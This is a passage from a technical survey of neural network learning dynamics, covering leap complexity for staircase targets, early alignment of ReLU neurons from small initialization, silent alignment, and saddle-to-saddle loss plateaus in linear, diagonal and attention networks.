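Ordinary training updates both layers together, but the proof of learnability does not cover this case. Abbe and colleagues simulated it on the four-step staircase z_1 + z_1 z_2 + … + z_1⋯z_4. They used 100 input coordinates, 100 neurons, batches of 150 samples and a sigmoid activation shifted horizontally by 0.5. Averaged over ten runs, the network learned the products in order of degree and then fit the whole target.

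The limiting process, which does not depend on d, tracked these runs closely until they converged. This agreement is closer than the theory guarantees, because 100 neurons and a step size of ½ are far from the limit, and the proven error bound grows very quickly with training time. The experiment supports the reduction and the order of learning, but it does not test the exponents 2^(k−1), which apply to the very start of training with fixed output weights.

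### What happens when a step is missing

Now remove the middle step and take y = z_1 + z_1 z_2 z_3. The weight u_1 grows as before. For the other two, the same expansion gives

du_2/dt ≈ a m_3 u_1 (u_2 + u_3), and the same for du_3/dt.

Each term on the right contains u_2 or u_3. If both start at zero, they stay there, however large u_1 becomes.

The argument does not depend on the approximation. Abbe and colleagues take the largest weight on any coordinate that no permitted order of products can reach. They prove that this weight grows at a rate of at most K(1 + t)² times itself, for some constant K, so it stays at zero. The network's output then has no component along any product that contains such a coordinate, and the error is at least the sum of those products' squared coefficients in the target. Changing the activation, the step sizes or the weight penalty does not lower this bound.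 In the example, the network learns z_1 and keeps a mean squared error of at least 1.

A real network starts with weights of about 1/√d instead of zero, so it eventually escapes. In simulations with d = 100, the four-step staircase without z_1 z_2 escaped after roughly d² samples, or 10,000. Removing z_1 z_2 z_3 as well raised the number of samples to roughly d^2.7, or about 250,000.

### Symmetric targets that get stuck

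The network fails to learn some targets that have the merged-staircase property. One example is y = z_1 + z_2 + z_1 z_3 + z_2 z_4, which stays the same if we swap z_1 with z_2 and z_3 with z_4. Since all the weights start at zero, training preserves this symmetry, and every neuron has u_1 = u_2 and u_3 = u_4 at all times. Swapping only z_3 and z_4 therefore doesn't change a neuron's output either, so the network must give z_1 z_3, z_1 z_4, z_2 z_3 and z_2 z_4 the same coefficient. Their coefficients in the target are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The error is smallest when the network uses ½ for all four, which leaves a mean squared error of 1.

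Symmetry does not always prevent learning. The network learns z_1 + z_2 because that target needs equal weights. The case of z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + z_1 z_2 z_3 is less clear, because some network with three equal weights per neuron fits it perfectly, but the simulated process did not find that network. When Abbe and colleagues changed the coefficients of z_2 and z_3 to 0.99 and 1.01, the process learned the target.

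The failures have measure zero, so coefficients drawn at random will avoid them. But the targets people write down often have this kind of symmetry. Abbe and colleagues did not characterise all the exceptions, which may include targets without any symmetry.

### Leap complexity: the price of a larger jump

The 2022 result separates targets learnable with order d samples from those that need more, but it doesn't show how many more. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) proposed an answer in *SGD learning on neural networks*. In any ordering of the target's products, each product adds some number of new coordinates. The leap complexity, or leap, is the largest of these numbers, minimized over all orderings. A target with the merged-staircase property has leap 1 (leaving aside constants).

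They conjecture that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a fresh sample at each step needs about d^(leap − 1) steps, or about d if that is larger, up to logarithmic factors. This would hold for fully connected networks of any fixed depth, apart from symmetric exceptions.

| Target | Leap | Conjectured steps |
|---|---|---|
| z_1 + z_1 z_2 + … + z_1⋯z_6 | 1 | d |
| z_1 z_2 z_3 + z_1⋯z_6 | 3 | d² |
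| z_1⋯z_6 | 6 | d⁵ |

With d = 100, adding the single product z_1 z_2 z_3 to the last target would cut the number of steps from about ten billion to about ten thousand.

The exponent comes from two requirements, one on the signal and one on the noise. Suppose the target is one product of D coordinates, with D at least 3. The relevant weights then all start at 1/√d and follow du/dt ≈ u^(D−1), so they take a time of about d^((D−2)/2) to reach order one. Training with n steps of size η covers a time ηn, which must be at least that long. The random errors of single-sample gradients add up to about η√n, which must stay below the starting weight 1/√d to avoid swamping it. Dividing the first requirement by the second gives √n of at least d^((D−1)/2), and so n of at least d^(D−1).

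For Gaussian inputs, each new coordinate adds the degree of its Hermite polynomial to the size of the jump. The target h_3(z_1) therefore has leap 3. For a single-index target, the leap equals the information exponent, but in general the leap also covers later jumps, while the information exponent describes only the start of training. Once the network has found a coordinate, higher degrees in that coordinate add nothing to the size of later jumps, so the target h_2(z_1) + h_2(z_2) + h_2(z_3) + h_3(z_1) h_8(z_3) has leap 2 despite its last term.

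Gaussian inputs also have no preferred axes, so the leap must not depend on the choice of axes. The target z_1 + z_2 + z_1 z_2 has leap 1 in these coordinates. In the rotated coordinates v_1 = (z_1 + z_2)/√2 and v_2 = (z_1 − z_2)/√2, it becomes √2 v_1 + ½(v_1² − v_2²), which has leap 2 because v_2 appears only through its square. Abbe and colleagues therefore take the largest leap over all rotations, which is 2 here.

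### How well the leap conjecture stands up

The proof covers much less than the conjecture. It assumes Gaussian inputs, nested products in which every jump has size at least 2, layer-by-layer training and a projection that keeps the hidden weights bounded. With a constant step size, it gives the right total time but overestimates the time for the smaller jumps, because the step must be small enough for the largest jump.

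One experiment trained both layers at once, with 300 neurons and d = 100, on a target made of z_1 and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 coordinates. The network found these in roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, as the conjecture predicts for jumps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. The simulations from 2022 agree less well. Their two targets have leaps 2 and 3, for which the conjecture gives d and d², but training escaped at about d² and d^2.7. All these figures come from a single dimension, where constants and logarithms can easily be mistaken for part of an exponent. The 2022 paper had guessed a lower scaling, d^(leap/2), for leaps above 2. The 2023 paper keeps that guess only for training that reuses its samples.

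Lower bounds offer some further support. For ±1 inputs, Abbe and colleagues prove that any algorithm limited to noisy averages of the label times a function of the input has complexity of at least order d^leap. This matches the conjectured total running time, since each SGD step takes about d operations. For Gaussian inputs they prove only d^(leap/2). These bounds do not strictly apply to SGD, which sees individual samples rather than noisy averages. According to *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026), small changes to the gradient procedure easily get around bounds of this type. Stronger bounds cover algorithms that may average any function of input and label, but even these can mislead. In one example they give a complexity polynomial in d, while SGD on a simple sparsely connected network finds the unknown coordinate in about log d steps. The leap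 is best read as a measure of how long plain one-pass SGD on the square loss takes, not of how hard a target is for every gradient method.

The leap also does not measure how hard it is to fit the target once the network has found its coordinates. For a fixed small P, this difficulty changes only the constants, but those can matter. On the leap-1 target z_1 + z_1 z_2 + z_1 z_2 z_3 with Gaussian inputs, a two-layer network of 1,000 neurons quickly aligned with the three coordinates but then struggled to fit the products. A five-layer network did better.

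The omission becomes serious when P grows with d. A target that contains every single coordinate plus one product of all of them has leap 1 for any d. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) uses a narrower class, hierarchical staircase functions, whose definition also counts how many earlier terms each new term combines. Basic staircases, where each product extends an earlier one by a single coordinate, combine only two terms at a time. For some merged staircases with about d/2 products, the number of terms combined is unbounded as d grows.

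### Biased inputs remove most of the hard cases

The results so far assume that +1 and −1 are equally likely. *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2025) shows how much they depend on that assumption. Suppose each coordinate z_i has mean μ_i, and write z_i = μ_i + δ_i. Then the target z_1 z_2 z_3 contains the term μ_2 μ_3 δ_1 and similar terms for the other two coordinates. If all three means are 0.3, each coordinate has a linear coefficient of 0.09, so the target's leap drops from 3 to 1.

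They proved that if the means are drawn at random from an interval [−η, η] of fixed width, every relevant coordinate has a linear coefficient of constant size with high probability. About d² samples are then enough for a two-layer ReLU network to learn any target on a fixed number k of coordinates, whatever its leap, including the symmetric targets. Their training procedure takes one gradient step on the hidden layer, with a modified loss, and then fits the output layer.

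The amount of training needed grows quickly as the bias shrinks, like 1/η to a power proportional to k. A product of six coordinates with means of 0.3 has linear coefficients of 0.3⁵, or about 0.002. For any given set of means, some targets remain hard, such as the product of the centred coordinates δ_i, but they are rare and a small shift in the means makes them easy.

Cornacchia and colleagues also trained both layers together, with 512 ReLU neurons, on the target z_1 + z_1 z_2 z_3 + z_1⋯z_6 in 50 dimensions. With unbiased inputs, the error dropped sharply as the network learned z_1, then stalled. As they raised η from 0 to 0.5, the stalls gradually disappeared and the training time grew more slowly with the dimension.

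## How ReLU neurons choose directions before they grow

The calculations so far use the activation's derivatives at zero, which the ReLU lacks. But on a finite training set, a ReLU neuron's slope is 1 on some points and 0 on the rest. As long as those two groups stay the same and the network's output is negligible, the neuron's weights follow a simple linear equation. Maennel and colleagues used this to argue that neurons with very small starting weights turn towards a few directions set by the data while the loss hardly changes.

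### Cones and driving vectors

Let the training set be n points x_k with labels y_k. Each point splits weight space in two: on one side w·x_k > 0 and the neuron is active on x_k, and on the other side it is not. Together these borders cut weight space into cones, and all weight vectors in one cone are active on the same points. As long as f is close to zero, a neuron obeys

dw/dt = a D(w) and da/dt = w·D(w),

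D(w) = (1/n) Σ y_k x_k, summed over the points with w·x_k > 0.

The driving vector D is the same throughout a cone. If the output weight a is positive, active points with positive labels attract the neuron and active points with negative labels repel it. If a is negative, these effects reverse.

The inner product of w and D(w) is

G(w) = w·D(w) = (1/n) Σ_k y_k σ(w·x_k),

the correlation between the label and the neuron's activation. Multiplied by a, it becomes the neuron's utility, the correlation between its output and the residual. Inside each cone, D is the gradient of G. On the unit sphere, the direction of a neuron with positive a therefore climbs G by the steepest route, and the direction of a neuron with negative a descends it.

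Sometimes the motion on both sides of a border is towards it. A neuron that reaches such a border stays on it and can only slide along it, driven by the projection of D onto the border. This happens only at the border of a point whose label has the opposite sign to a, because such a point repels the neuron as soon as the neuron becomes active on it.

### Why directions settle first

Suppose |a| = ‖w‖ at the start. The conservation law for a² − ‖w‖² keeps the two equal. Write w = e^r u, where u is a unit vector and r is the logarithm of the length, and let s be the sign of a. The equations become

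dr/dt = s G(u)

du/dt = s [ D(u) − (u·D(u)) u ].

Neither right-hand side contains r, so the direction turns at the same speed whatever the starting scale λ. Within one cone, the angle θ between u and sD follows dθ/dt = −‖D‖ sin θ, with the solution

tan(θ/2) = tan(θ_0/2) e^{−‖D‖t}.

A neuron that starts at right angles to sD and stays in its cone is within 6 degrees of sD when ‖D‖t = 3. By then its length has grown only about tenfold, for example from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵. With that starting length, it doesn't reach length one until ‖D‖t ≈ 14.5. If it started at 10⁻¹², it would turn just as fast but wouldn't reach length one until ‖D‖t ≈ 28.

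### Extremal vectors in a small example

A neuron stops turning when it points along its own driving vector or directly against it. Boursier and Flammarion call a non-zero driving vector extremal if it or its negative lies in the cone or border associated with it. Scaled to unit length, these vectors are the critical points of G on the unit sphere. Maennel and colleagues use the term only for strict local maxima, where neurons with positive output weights gather, and strict local minima, where neurons with negative output weights gather.

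This example uses three points in the plane: P = (1, 0) with label 3, Q = (−2, 1) with label 3, and R = (1, 1) with label −3. The labels are multiples of three so that the factor 1/n cancels. The points produce six cones, listed here by the angle of w.

| Angle of w | Active points | Driving vector D | Angle of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| −90° to −45° | P | (1, 0) | 0° |
| −45° to 63.4° | P, R | (0, −1) | −90° |
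| 63.4° to 90° | P, Q, R | (−2, 0) | 180° |
| 90° to 135° | Q, R | (−3, 0) | 180° |
| 135° to 243.4° | Q | (−2, 1) | 153.4° |
| 243.4° to 270° | none | (0, 0) | – |

Only the cone from 135° to 243.4° contains its own driving vector, which points at Q and has length √5 ≈ 2.24. Two more extremal vectors lie on borders between cones. Neurons with positive output weights reach the border at −45° from both sides, because P pulls them up to it and R pushes them back. The projection of D onto this border has length 0.71. Neurons with negative output weights reach the border at 63.4° from both sides, where the projection has length 0.89.

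Whatever the network's width, the neurons that remain active gather on three directions. If the starting directions are uniformly random, half of the neurons with positive output weights turn towards Q and 43% turn to −45°. The other 7% start in the cone with no active points and never move. Among neurons with negative output weights, 55% turn to 63.4° and the other 45% end up inactive on all three points. Neurons inactive on all three points are "dead" and play no further part in training.

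The number of cones is at most of order 3ⁿ or n^d, whichever is smaller, but most cones contain no extremal vector. Boursier and Flammarion note that earlier studies of complete training runs found only one or two extremal vectors in their data sets, apart from one study with four. Maennel and colleagues draw their main conclusion from the finite number of extremal vectors: as λ goes to zero, training can produce only finitely many functions for a given data set, and that number does not depend on the size of the network.

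### From an infinitesimal limit to a theorem

The 2018 argument holds in the limit as the weights go to zero. Its bound on the alignment time is the number of cones times ΔG/(D_min sin δ)², where ΔG is the range of G on the sphere, D_min is the length of the shortest non-zero driving vector and δ is the tolerated angle. For the three points above and δ = 6°, the bound is several thousand units of time, although most neurons align within about three. To guarantee that the output stays negligible until the bound is reached, λ would have to be around e^(−15,000).

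Boursier and Flammarion proved a version for finite λ, with |a| ≥ ‖w‖ at the start. If D_max is the length of the longest driving vector and ε any constant below one third, their alignment phase ends at

τ = ε ln(1/λ)/D_max.

If λ is below a threshold, no output weight grows by more than a factor λ^(−2ε) before τ, so the network's output is still tiny. At time τ, each neuron that meets the conditions below either is dead or points along an extremal direction, with an error that vanishes as λ goes to zero. The theorem has these conditions:

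- The data come from a continuous distribution. This excludes coincidences such as a driving vector that lies exactly on the edge of its cone.
- G has no saddle point, because a neuron can linger near a saddle for an arbitrarily long time. Data in two dimensions never produce one. A variant of the theorem allows saddles but places stronger conditions on the neurons.
- The neuron does not start too close to the direction opposite to the one it should take, where turning is very slow. If its weights ever reach zero, they stay there.

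The threshold on λ depends on the data but not on the width m, so the theorem also holds for infinitely wide networks. Boursier and Flammarion use this to show that alignment can keep a network of any width from fitting three simple points. They do not know how the threshold changes with the number of samples or the dimension.

The error bound also shrinks slowly as λ decreases. It scales as λ^(ε‖D‖/D_max), which is about λ^0.22 for the direction of Q and ε = 0.3, so a bound ten times smaller requires a λ about 30,000 times smaller. The theorem establishes that alignment happens and when, but its error bound is loose at the values of λ people use.

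### Other networks, and neurons that fall behind

*Directional Convergence Near Small Initializations and Saddles in Two-Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Kumar and Haupt, 2024) proves a related result for every network whose output quadruples when all its weights double. This class includes two-layer ReLU networks and deep ReLU networks in which only two layers train. The result concerns the direction of the whole weight vector rather than of each neuron. Unless the weights shrink towards zero, this direction approaches a stationary point of the correlation between the network's outputs and the labels, with the weights restricted to the unit sphere. The proof assumes that the gradient flow has a unique solution, which is not guaranteed for ReLU networks, and the paper does not specify how small the initial weights must be.

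One experiment used 20 neurons with the squared ReLU, starting weights of about 10⁻⁵ and 50 training points. Over 50,000 steps the loss barely changed, but every neuron's direction converged.

In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) studied how unequally the aligned neurons grow. A neuron at an extremal direction grows like e^{‖D‖t}, so the neurons with the longest driving vector grow fastest. In the three-point example, if all neurons start at length 10⁻⁶, those along Q reach 0.1 when those at 63.4° are at about 0.0001 and those at −45° are at about 0.00004. Their outputs differ by a much larger factor, because a neuron's output scales with the square of its length.

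Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that, for small enough weights, only neurons at the global extrema of G, where |G| is largest, matter at the end of this phase. The number of neurons needed to find a particular global extremum with probability 1 − δ grows only as log(1/δ). Their proof uses a slightly smoothed ReLU and an odd input dimension, which they consider a technical restriction. This result is more informative than alignment alone about which feature a network learns first, because a neuron can align perfectly and still be too small to affect the prediction.

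### Alignment times for well-separated classes

For general data, the time to align depends on how the cones are arranged. In *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, Min, Mallada and Vidal (2024) found an explicit bound on this time for two classes with labels +1 and −1. They assume that the inner product of two inputs is positive if they are in the same class and negative if they are in different classes. The separation μ is the smallest absolute value of these inner products after normalising the inputs.

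Under this assumption, a neuron with positive output weight can gain positive points and lose negative ones, but never the reverse. Its list of active points therefore changes at most n times. Each change takes a time of at most order 1/(k√μ), where k is the number of active points at that moment. Summing 1/k over the changes gives a logarithm, so every neuron reaches its final cone in a time of order

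log(n)/√μ,

when the loss is a sum over the n points instead of an average. In its final cone, the neuron is active on exactly the points of one class, or on none.

This time does not depend on the starting scale, but the output must stay small throughout it. The proof therefore requires starting weights of order exp(−(n/√μ) log n), divided by the square root of the width. For 100 points and μ = 0.25, ignoring constants, the exponential is about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, too small for standard floating-point numbers.

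Two other papers prove similar alignment results. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) derives an alignment phase of logarithmic duration for networks with several outputs. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) studies ordinary gradient descent on a linear target. It shows that neurons come close to the target direction or its opposite within a constant number of steps if the step size is inversely proportional to the norm of the target's weight vector.

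### Tests on digits and simple curves

Min and colleagues tested their prediction on handwritten 0s and 1s from the MNIST dataset. They subtracted the mean image because raw pixel values are non-negative, so no two raw images can have a negative inner product. The network had 50 neurons and starting weights of about 10⁻⁶, far larger than the proof allows.

After about 2,000 steps, the neurons were closely aligned with the sum of the images in one class or the other. The loss began to fall only after about 3,000 steps. At that point the alignment weakened, and Min and colleagues suspect this is because the centred images only approximately satisfy the separation assumption. When they trained the hidden layer alone, the two phases disappeared.

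Maennel and colleagues ran their experiments on simpler, one-dimensional data. For a neuron with one input and a bias, the direction of the weights determines where the output has a kink. In their runs, the kinks moved to a few shared positions while the loss stayed almost constant. When they sampled points from a W-shaped, piecewise-linear function, the kinks gathered at its corners, so the complexity of the fit depended on the function rather than the number of samples.

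On MNIST, they compared ordinary training with an algorithm that adds one neuron at a time and trains the network after each addition, to imitate the limit of vanishing weights. With many training images, the two had similar test accuracy. With few images, ordinary training did better, but averaging several of the grown networks reduced the difference. The results support the idealised model of training. Unlike Min and colleagues, however, they did not measure whether neurons on real images take the predicted directions.

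### Condensation

Neurons with smooth activations also condense onto a few directions, but in ReLU networks many neurons may die along the way and others may stop on borders.

Wang and Ma (2023), in *Understanding Multi-phase Optimization Dynamics and Rich Nonlinear Behaviors of ReLU Networks*, calculated how many neurons meet each fate in one case. Their data consist of copies of two nearby points with opposite labels, with more copies of the positive one. The output weights are fixed, half of them positive and half negative, and the hidden weights start much smaller than the output weights. After a short time, with high probability:

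- Between 21% and 29% of all neurons have a positive output weight and point along the label-weighted mean of the data.
- Between 7.5% and 20.5% have a negative output weight and lie on the border of the positive point.
- The rest, at least half of the network, are dead and remain so.

The hidden weights do not grow exponentially here because the output weights are fixed. They still align early because the change aDt soon exceeds their tiny starting values. The relative size of the hidden and output weights therefore matters, which may explain why Min and colleagues did not see two phases when they trained only the hidden layer.

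The data determine which directions neurons share. Neurons that share a direction grow by the same factor, so their relative sizes depend on their random initial weights. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) tested this with stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time, in 20 dimensions and with 4, 16 or 64 neurons. It predicted each neuron's share of the fitted function from that neuron's initial weights. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between predicted and observed shares was at least 0.948 at every width.

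### How long the loss stays flat

During alignment, the loss curve has an initial plateau. Chen, Luo and Wang (2024), in *On Multi-Stage Loss Dynamics in Neural Networks*, calculated how long it lasts for wide networks with a smooth activation similar to tanh. They assume that the inputs are white, g has length one, and all weights start at a random size of about m^(−α) with α above ½.

A simple estimate gives their result. The output is a sum over m neurons, each with a product a w of size about m^(−2α). Both layers grow like e^t along g, so the products grow like e^{2t}. The sum m·m^(−2α)·e^{2t} reaches order one when

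t ≈ (α − ½) log m.

For α = 1 and 10,000 neurons, that is about 4.6 units of time. They prove that the first large drop in the loss ends at this time, to leading order in log m. As the drop begins, the output weights and the lengths of the hidden vectors have nearly the same distribution across the network, even though both were initialized at random.

### Silent alignment

Alignment also changes the tangent kernel, which determines how a small training step on one input affects the prediction at another. In *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) showed that the kernel can take its final shape before the loss falls and then change only in overall scale, which they call silent alignment.

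They derived it for a two-layer linear network with hidden weight matrix W and output vector a. Its kernel is

K(x, x′) = xᵀWᵀW x′ + ‖a‖² x·x′.

Suppose the inputs are white and the target is y = s β·x, where β is a unit vector, and let σ here be the scale of the initial weights. By about time 1/s, W has turned towards β and the kernel is proportional to xᵀ(ββᵀ + I)x′. The loss starts to fall only later, at about (1/s) log(s/σ²). For s = 1 and σ = 0.01, these times are about 1 and 9.

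Under gradient flow, each prediction changes at a rate equal to the kernel times the residuals. If the kernel has a fixed shape and only its scale g(t) varies, g(t) affects the speed of training but not its path. The network then ends with the same predictions as kernel regression, a linear method, using the final kernel from the start. Unlike a lazy network's kernel, this one has adapted to the data.

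In a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened MNIST images of zeros and ones, the kernel's alignment with the labels levelled off at a training time of about 50, before the loss began to fall at about 300. Regression with the final kernel closely matched the network's predictions on test images, but regression with the initial kernel did not. Atanasov and colleagues saw the same order of events in a convolutional network trained on 100 whitened CIFAR-10 images.

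These results depend heavily on whitening, however. With correlated inputs, the later turn from g to β happens while the loss is falling, as in the earlier linear example. The less the CIFAR-10 images were whitened, the worse the match with the final kernel became, though it remained much better than the match with the initial kernel. Depth also removes the clean separation between alignment and fitting times. In linear networks with L ≥ 3 layers, both take a time proportional to σ^(−(L−2)), although alignment still came first in simulations.

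ReLU networks face another obstacle even when they align well at first. In the three-point example, the neurons along Q are active only on Q, so they fit that point without changing the network's output at the other two. Once the residual at Q is zero, Q no longer repels the small neurons with negative output weights, and they turn from 63.4° to 90°. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) proves that, when all inputs are orthogonal to one another, small neurons realign in a similar way after the first neuron grows.

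## After the first feature: plateaus, drops and the order of the rest

Once the first neurons have grown, they fit part of the label, and the residual is no longer close to the label. The neurons that are still small follow the same equations as before, but with the new residual. If the large neurons settle before another small one grows, repeating the early analysis from this point can identify the second feature, and then the third.

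The loss of a network trained from small weights often falls in steps, which may be because training passes near a series of stationary points, where the gradient is zero. If σ(0) = 0, a neuron whose weights are all zero adds nothing to the output and receives no gradient. So when the large neurons have stopped improving and the rest are near zero, the network is near a stationary point. This point is usually a saddle, meaning that some directions still lead downhill. Researchers call moving from one saddle to the next "saddle-to-saddle dynamics".

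### Alternating Gradient Flows

Kunin and colleagues turned this picture into an algorithm, Alternating Gradient Flows. It calls small neurons dormant and large ones active, and all neurons start dormant. Each round has four steps:

1. Every dormant neuron climbs its own utility (its output's correlation with the residual) while the residual stays fixed.
2. The first dormant neuron to reach length 1 becomes active.
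3. The active neurons together minimise the loss by gradient flow. A neuron that shrinks back to zero in this step becomes dormant again.
4. The new residual defines new utilities for the dormant neurons, which keep the lengths and directions they had at the end of step 2.

The algorithm stops when no dormant neurons are left or the loss has reached a local minimum. It outputs a list of loss levels and the times of the drops between them. These times include only the waits in step 1, because the waits grow without bound as the starting scale λ goes to zero, while the duration of the drops in step 3 does not.

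### How long each wait lasts

Let ρ be the combined length of a neuron's weights, √(‖w‖² + a²). Near zero, the neuron's utility scales as a power κ of this length. For a linear or ReLU neuron κ is 2, because the output a σ(w·x) quadruples when both a and w double. For the activation σ(z) = z² it is 3. If U is the utility the neuron would have at length 1, its actual utility is U ρ^κ. Gradient flow climbs this function, which gives

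dρ/dt = κ U ρ^(κ−1).

The direction of the weights changes at a rate proportional to ρ^(κ−2).

Once the direction has settled, U is constant and we can integrate. A neuron that starts at length ρ_0 reaches length 1 at

t = log(1/ρ_0) / (2U) for κ = 2,

t = (ρ_0^(2−κ) − 1) / (κ(κ−2)U) for κ > 2.

With κ = 2 and ρ_0 = 0.001, a neuron with utility 0.5 becomes active at t ≈ 6.9, and one with utility 0.25 at t ≈ 13.8 if the first drop leaves its utility unchanged. The slower neuron is already growing before the first drop and reaches a length of about 0.03 by t = 6.9. With κ = 3 and the same starting length, a neuron with utility 0.5 becomes active only at t ≈ 666.

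For κ > 2, inserting the largest possible utility into the formula gives only a lower bound on the wait, because the time a neuron needs for turning is not negligible. Whatever κ is, a neuron finishes turning after its length has grown by some fixed factor. For κ = 2 this takes a fixed time, which is negligible next to log(1/ρ_0). For κ = 3 the neuron spends most of the wait near its starting length, so turning takes a fixed share of it.

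### Why luck matters more when κ exceeds 2

Suppose two neurons have utility 0.5 and start at lengths 0.001 and 0.0005. With κ = 2, both grow by the same factor, so when the first reaches 1, the second is at 0.5. With κ = 3, a neuron's relative growth rate is proportional to its length, so when the first reaches 1, the second has only doubled to 0.001.

Random starting weights can also matter more than utility. With κ = 2, a neuron with half the utility of one that started at 0.001 ties with it only if it started at about 0.03, which is 32 times as large. With κ = 3, starting twice as large is enough. So the data mostly determine which feature comes next when κ = 2, but the random starting weights also matter a lot when κ = 3.

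Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, proved versions of both statements for the approximate equations near zero. In linear networks, the strongest direction in the data outgrows the others in all neurons at once. For a class of networks with κ = 3, one neuron reaches order one while the others are still of order λ. They conjecture that this gap between neurons also appears at higher κ, perhaps more strongly.

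### Diagonal linear networks

The whole sequence is best understood in diagonal linear networks, which give each input coordinate its own pair of weights and compute f(x) = Σ_i u_i v_i x_i. Each pair acts as a neuron with κ = 2, and its largest utility is half the absolute correlation of x_i with the residual. In the limit of small λ, coordinate i becomes active when the signed correlation, integrated over time, reaches ±log(1/λ).

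Correlated inputs make the order less obvious. Let y = x_1 + 0.9 x_2, where x_1 and x_2 are independent with unit variance. A third coordinate x_3, also with unit variance, has correlation 0.6 with each of them but no effect of its own on the label. The three correlations with the label are 1, 0.9 and 1.14, so x_3 comes first. The algorithm then gives:

| Newly active | Time, in units of log(1/λ) | Coefficients of x_1, x_2, x_3 after the drop | Mean squared error |
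|---|---|---|---|
| x_3 | 0.88 | 0, 0, 1.14 | 0.51 |
| x_1 | 1.27 | 0.49, 0, 0.84 | 0.35 |
| x_2 | 1.59 | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0 |

The network first learns a proxy for the two real causes and discards it at the end. After the first drop in the loss, x_1 has a correlation of only 0.32 with the residual, and learning it from scratch would take 3.2 units of time. It takes only 0.39 because x_1 had already almost reached the threshold.

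In 2023 Pesme and Flammarion proved that gradient flow in these networks follows a recursive algorithm of this kind as the initial weights go to zero. Kunin and colleagues show that the loss drops in Alternating Gradient Flows, and their times, converge to those of that algorithm. This is the only setting in which they prove that their method tracks gradient flow. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) uses a method from physics and finds the same separation of times. Each coordinate has its own waiting time of order log(1/λ) and then converges in a time of order one. When the initial weights are large, all coordinates transition together.

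*Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the 2023 theorem to deeper diagonal networks with generic starting directions. With three layers, the wait before a coordinate is learned is inversely proportional to the starting scale and to the coordinate's correlation with the label, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the relative sizes of its initial weights. If a coordinate's three weights start near a common size c, the wait is about 1/c divided by the correlation. A coordinate with correlation 1 and c = 0.001 then takes about 1,000 units of time, while one with correlation 0.6 and c = 0.002 takes about 830 and is learned first.

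The initial weights can also change the final solution. When many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, the standard two-layer network ends at the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to be sparse. Zhao and colleagues prove that in the deeper networks, each absolute value in this sum is multiplied by that coordinate's distance. The final solution therefore favours coordinates that happened to start with a short distance.

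### Linear networks learn singular modes by size

For a fully connected linear network with several outputs, f(x) = AWx, Kunin and colleagues follow rank-one pieces of the product AW, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction. They don't follow individual neurons because mixing the hidden neurons by any invertible matrix, and undoing the mixture in the output layer, leaves the function unchanged. The pieces line up with the singular modes of the correlation matrix between outputs and inputs. Each mode is a pair of directions with a singular value s. A mode has utility s/2, so from starting scale λ it becomes active at about time log(1/λ)/s.

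With white inputs and strengths 3, 2 and 1, a network that starts at λ = 0.001 learns the three modes at about t = 2.3, 3.5 and 6.9. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) proves that this sequence occurs when the output weights start at zero and the hidden weights start as a small random matrix with orthogonal columns. If the network has enough hidden neurons, then in the limit as λ goes to zero, it has fully learned every mode stronger than 1/c and none of the weaker ones at time c log(1/λ). Earlier papers found the same sequence for related starting weights.

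For correlated inputs, the sequence is partly a conjecture. Kunin and colleagues propose that after k drops the network equals the best linear predictor of rank k. If so, the next mode learned is the strongest one in the correlation between the residual and the inputs. Their simulations agree closely with this, whether or not the input correlations align with the modes.

The loss shows visible steps only when the modes' strengths are well separated. At λ = 0.001, when a mode of strength 1 reaches order one, a mode of strength 0.9 is already at about 0.5. Martin and colleagues study the extreme case, in which the number of modes grows with the input dimension and the gaps between strengths shrink to zero. Learning then moves from strong modes to weak ones in a continuous front, and the loss falls smoothly instead of in separate drops. To see a sharp front in 500 dimensions, they started the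 hidden weights at about 10⁻²⁰. A network can therefore learn features in order even when its loss curve is smooth. Kunin and colleagues make a similar point about practical networks, whose loss curves often show no visible steps but might consist of many small ones.

Plateaus can occur even without small initial weights. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks from large, low-rank weights plus a small perturbation. The loss fell at once, then went through plateaus while the missing modes grew.

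Gradient noise doesn't seem to change this pattern much. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, modelled it as diffusion whose strength depends on the current weights. The diffusion along a mode peaks before the network has fully learned that mode. Their derivation assumes that the layers start aligned and balanced, but experiments without this assumption gave qualitatively the same result.

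### Linear attention learns principal components

Attention layers, the main component of transformers, let each position in a sequence use information from the others. Kunin and colleagues apply their algorithm to a simplified linear version. The network's input is a list of N examples (x_n, y_n) with y_n = β·x_n and a new β for every list, followed by one more x whose y the network must predict. Each attention head, the counterpart of a neuron, multiplies three sets of weights together, so κ = 3.

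A dormant head has the largest utility when it points along the highest-variance principal component of the inputs that no active head has learned yet. If that component has variance v, the largest utility is Nv²/(3√3), and a head of length ρ_0 needs a time of at least about √3/(Nv²ρ_0). A component with half the variance therefore takes at least four times as long for a head of the same length. The predicted sequence agrees with an earlier analysis of the same model and closely matches simulations. The same method predicts the order in which networks with squared activations learn frequencies in modular addition.

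Zhang and colleagues used linear attention to test the difference between κ = 2 and κ = 3:

| Change | Linear network (κ = 2) | Linear attention (κ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| More neurons or heads | Little effect | Shorter plateaus |
| All strengths in the data made equal | Only the first plateau remains | Shorter plateaus, but they remain |
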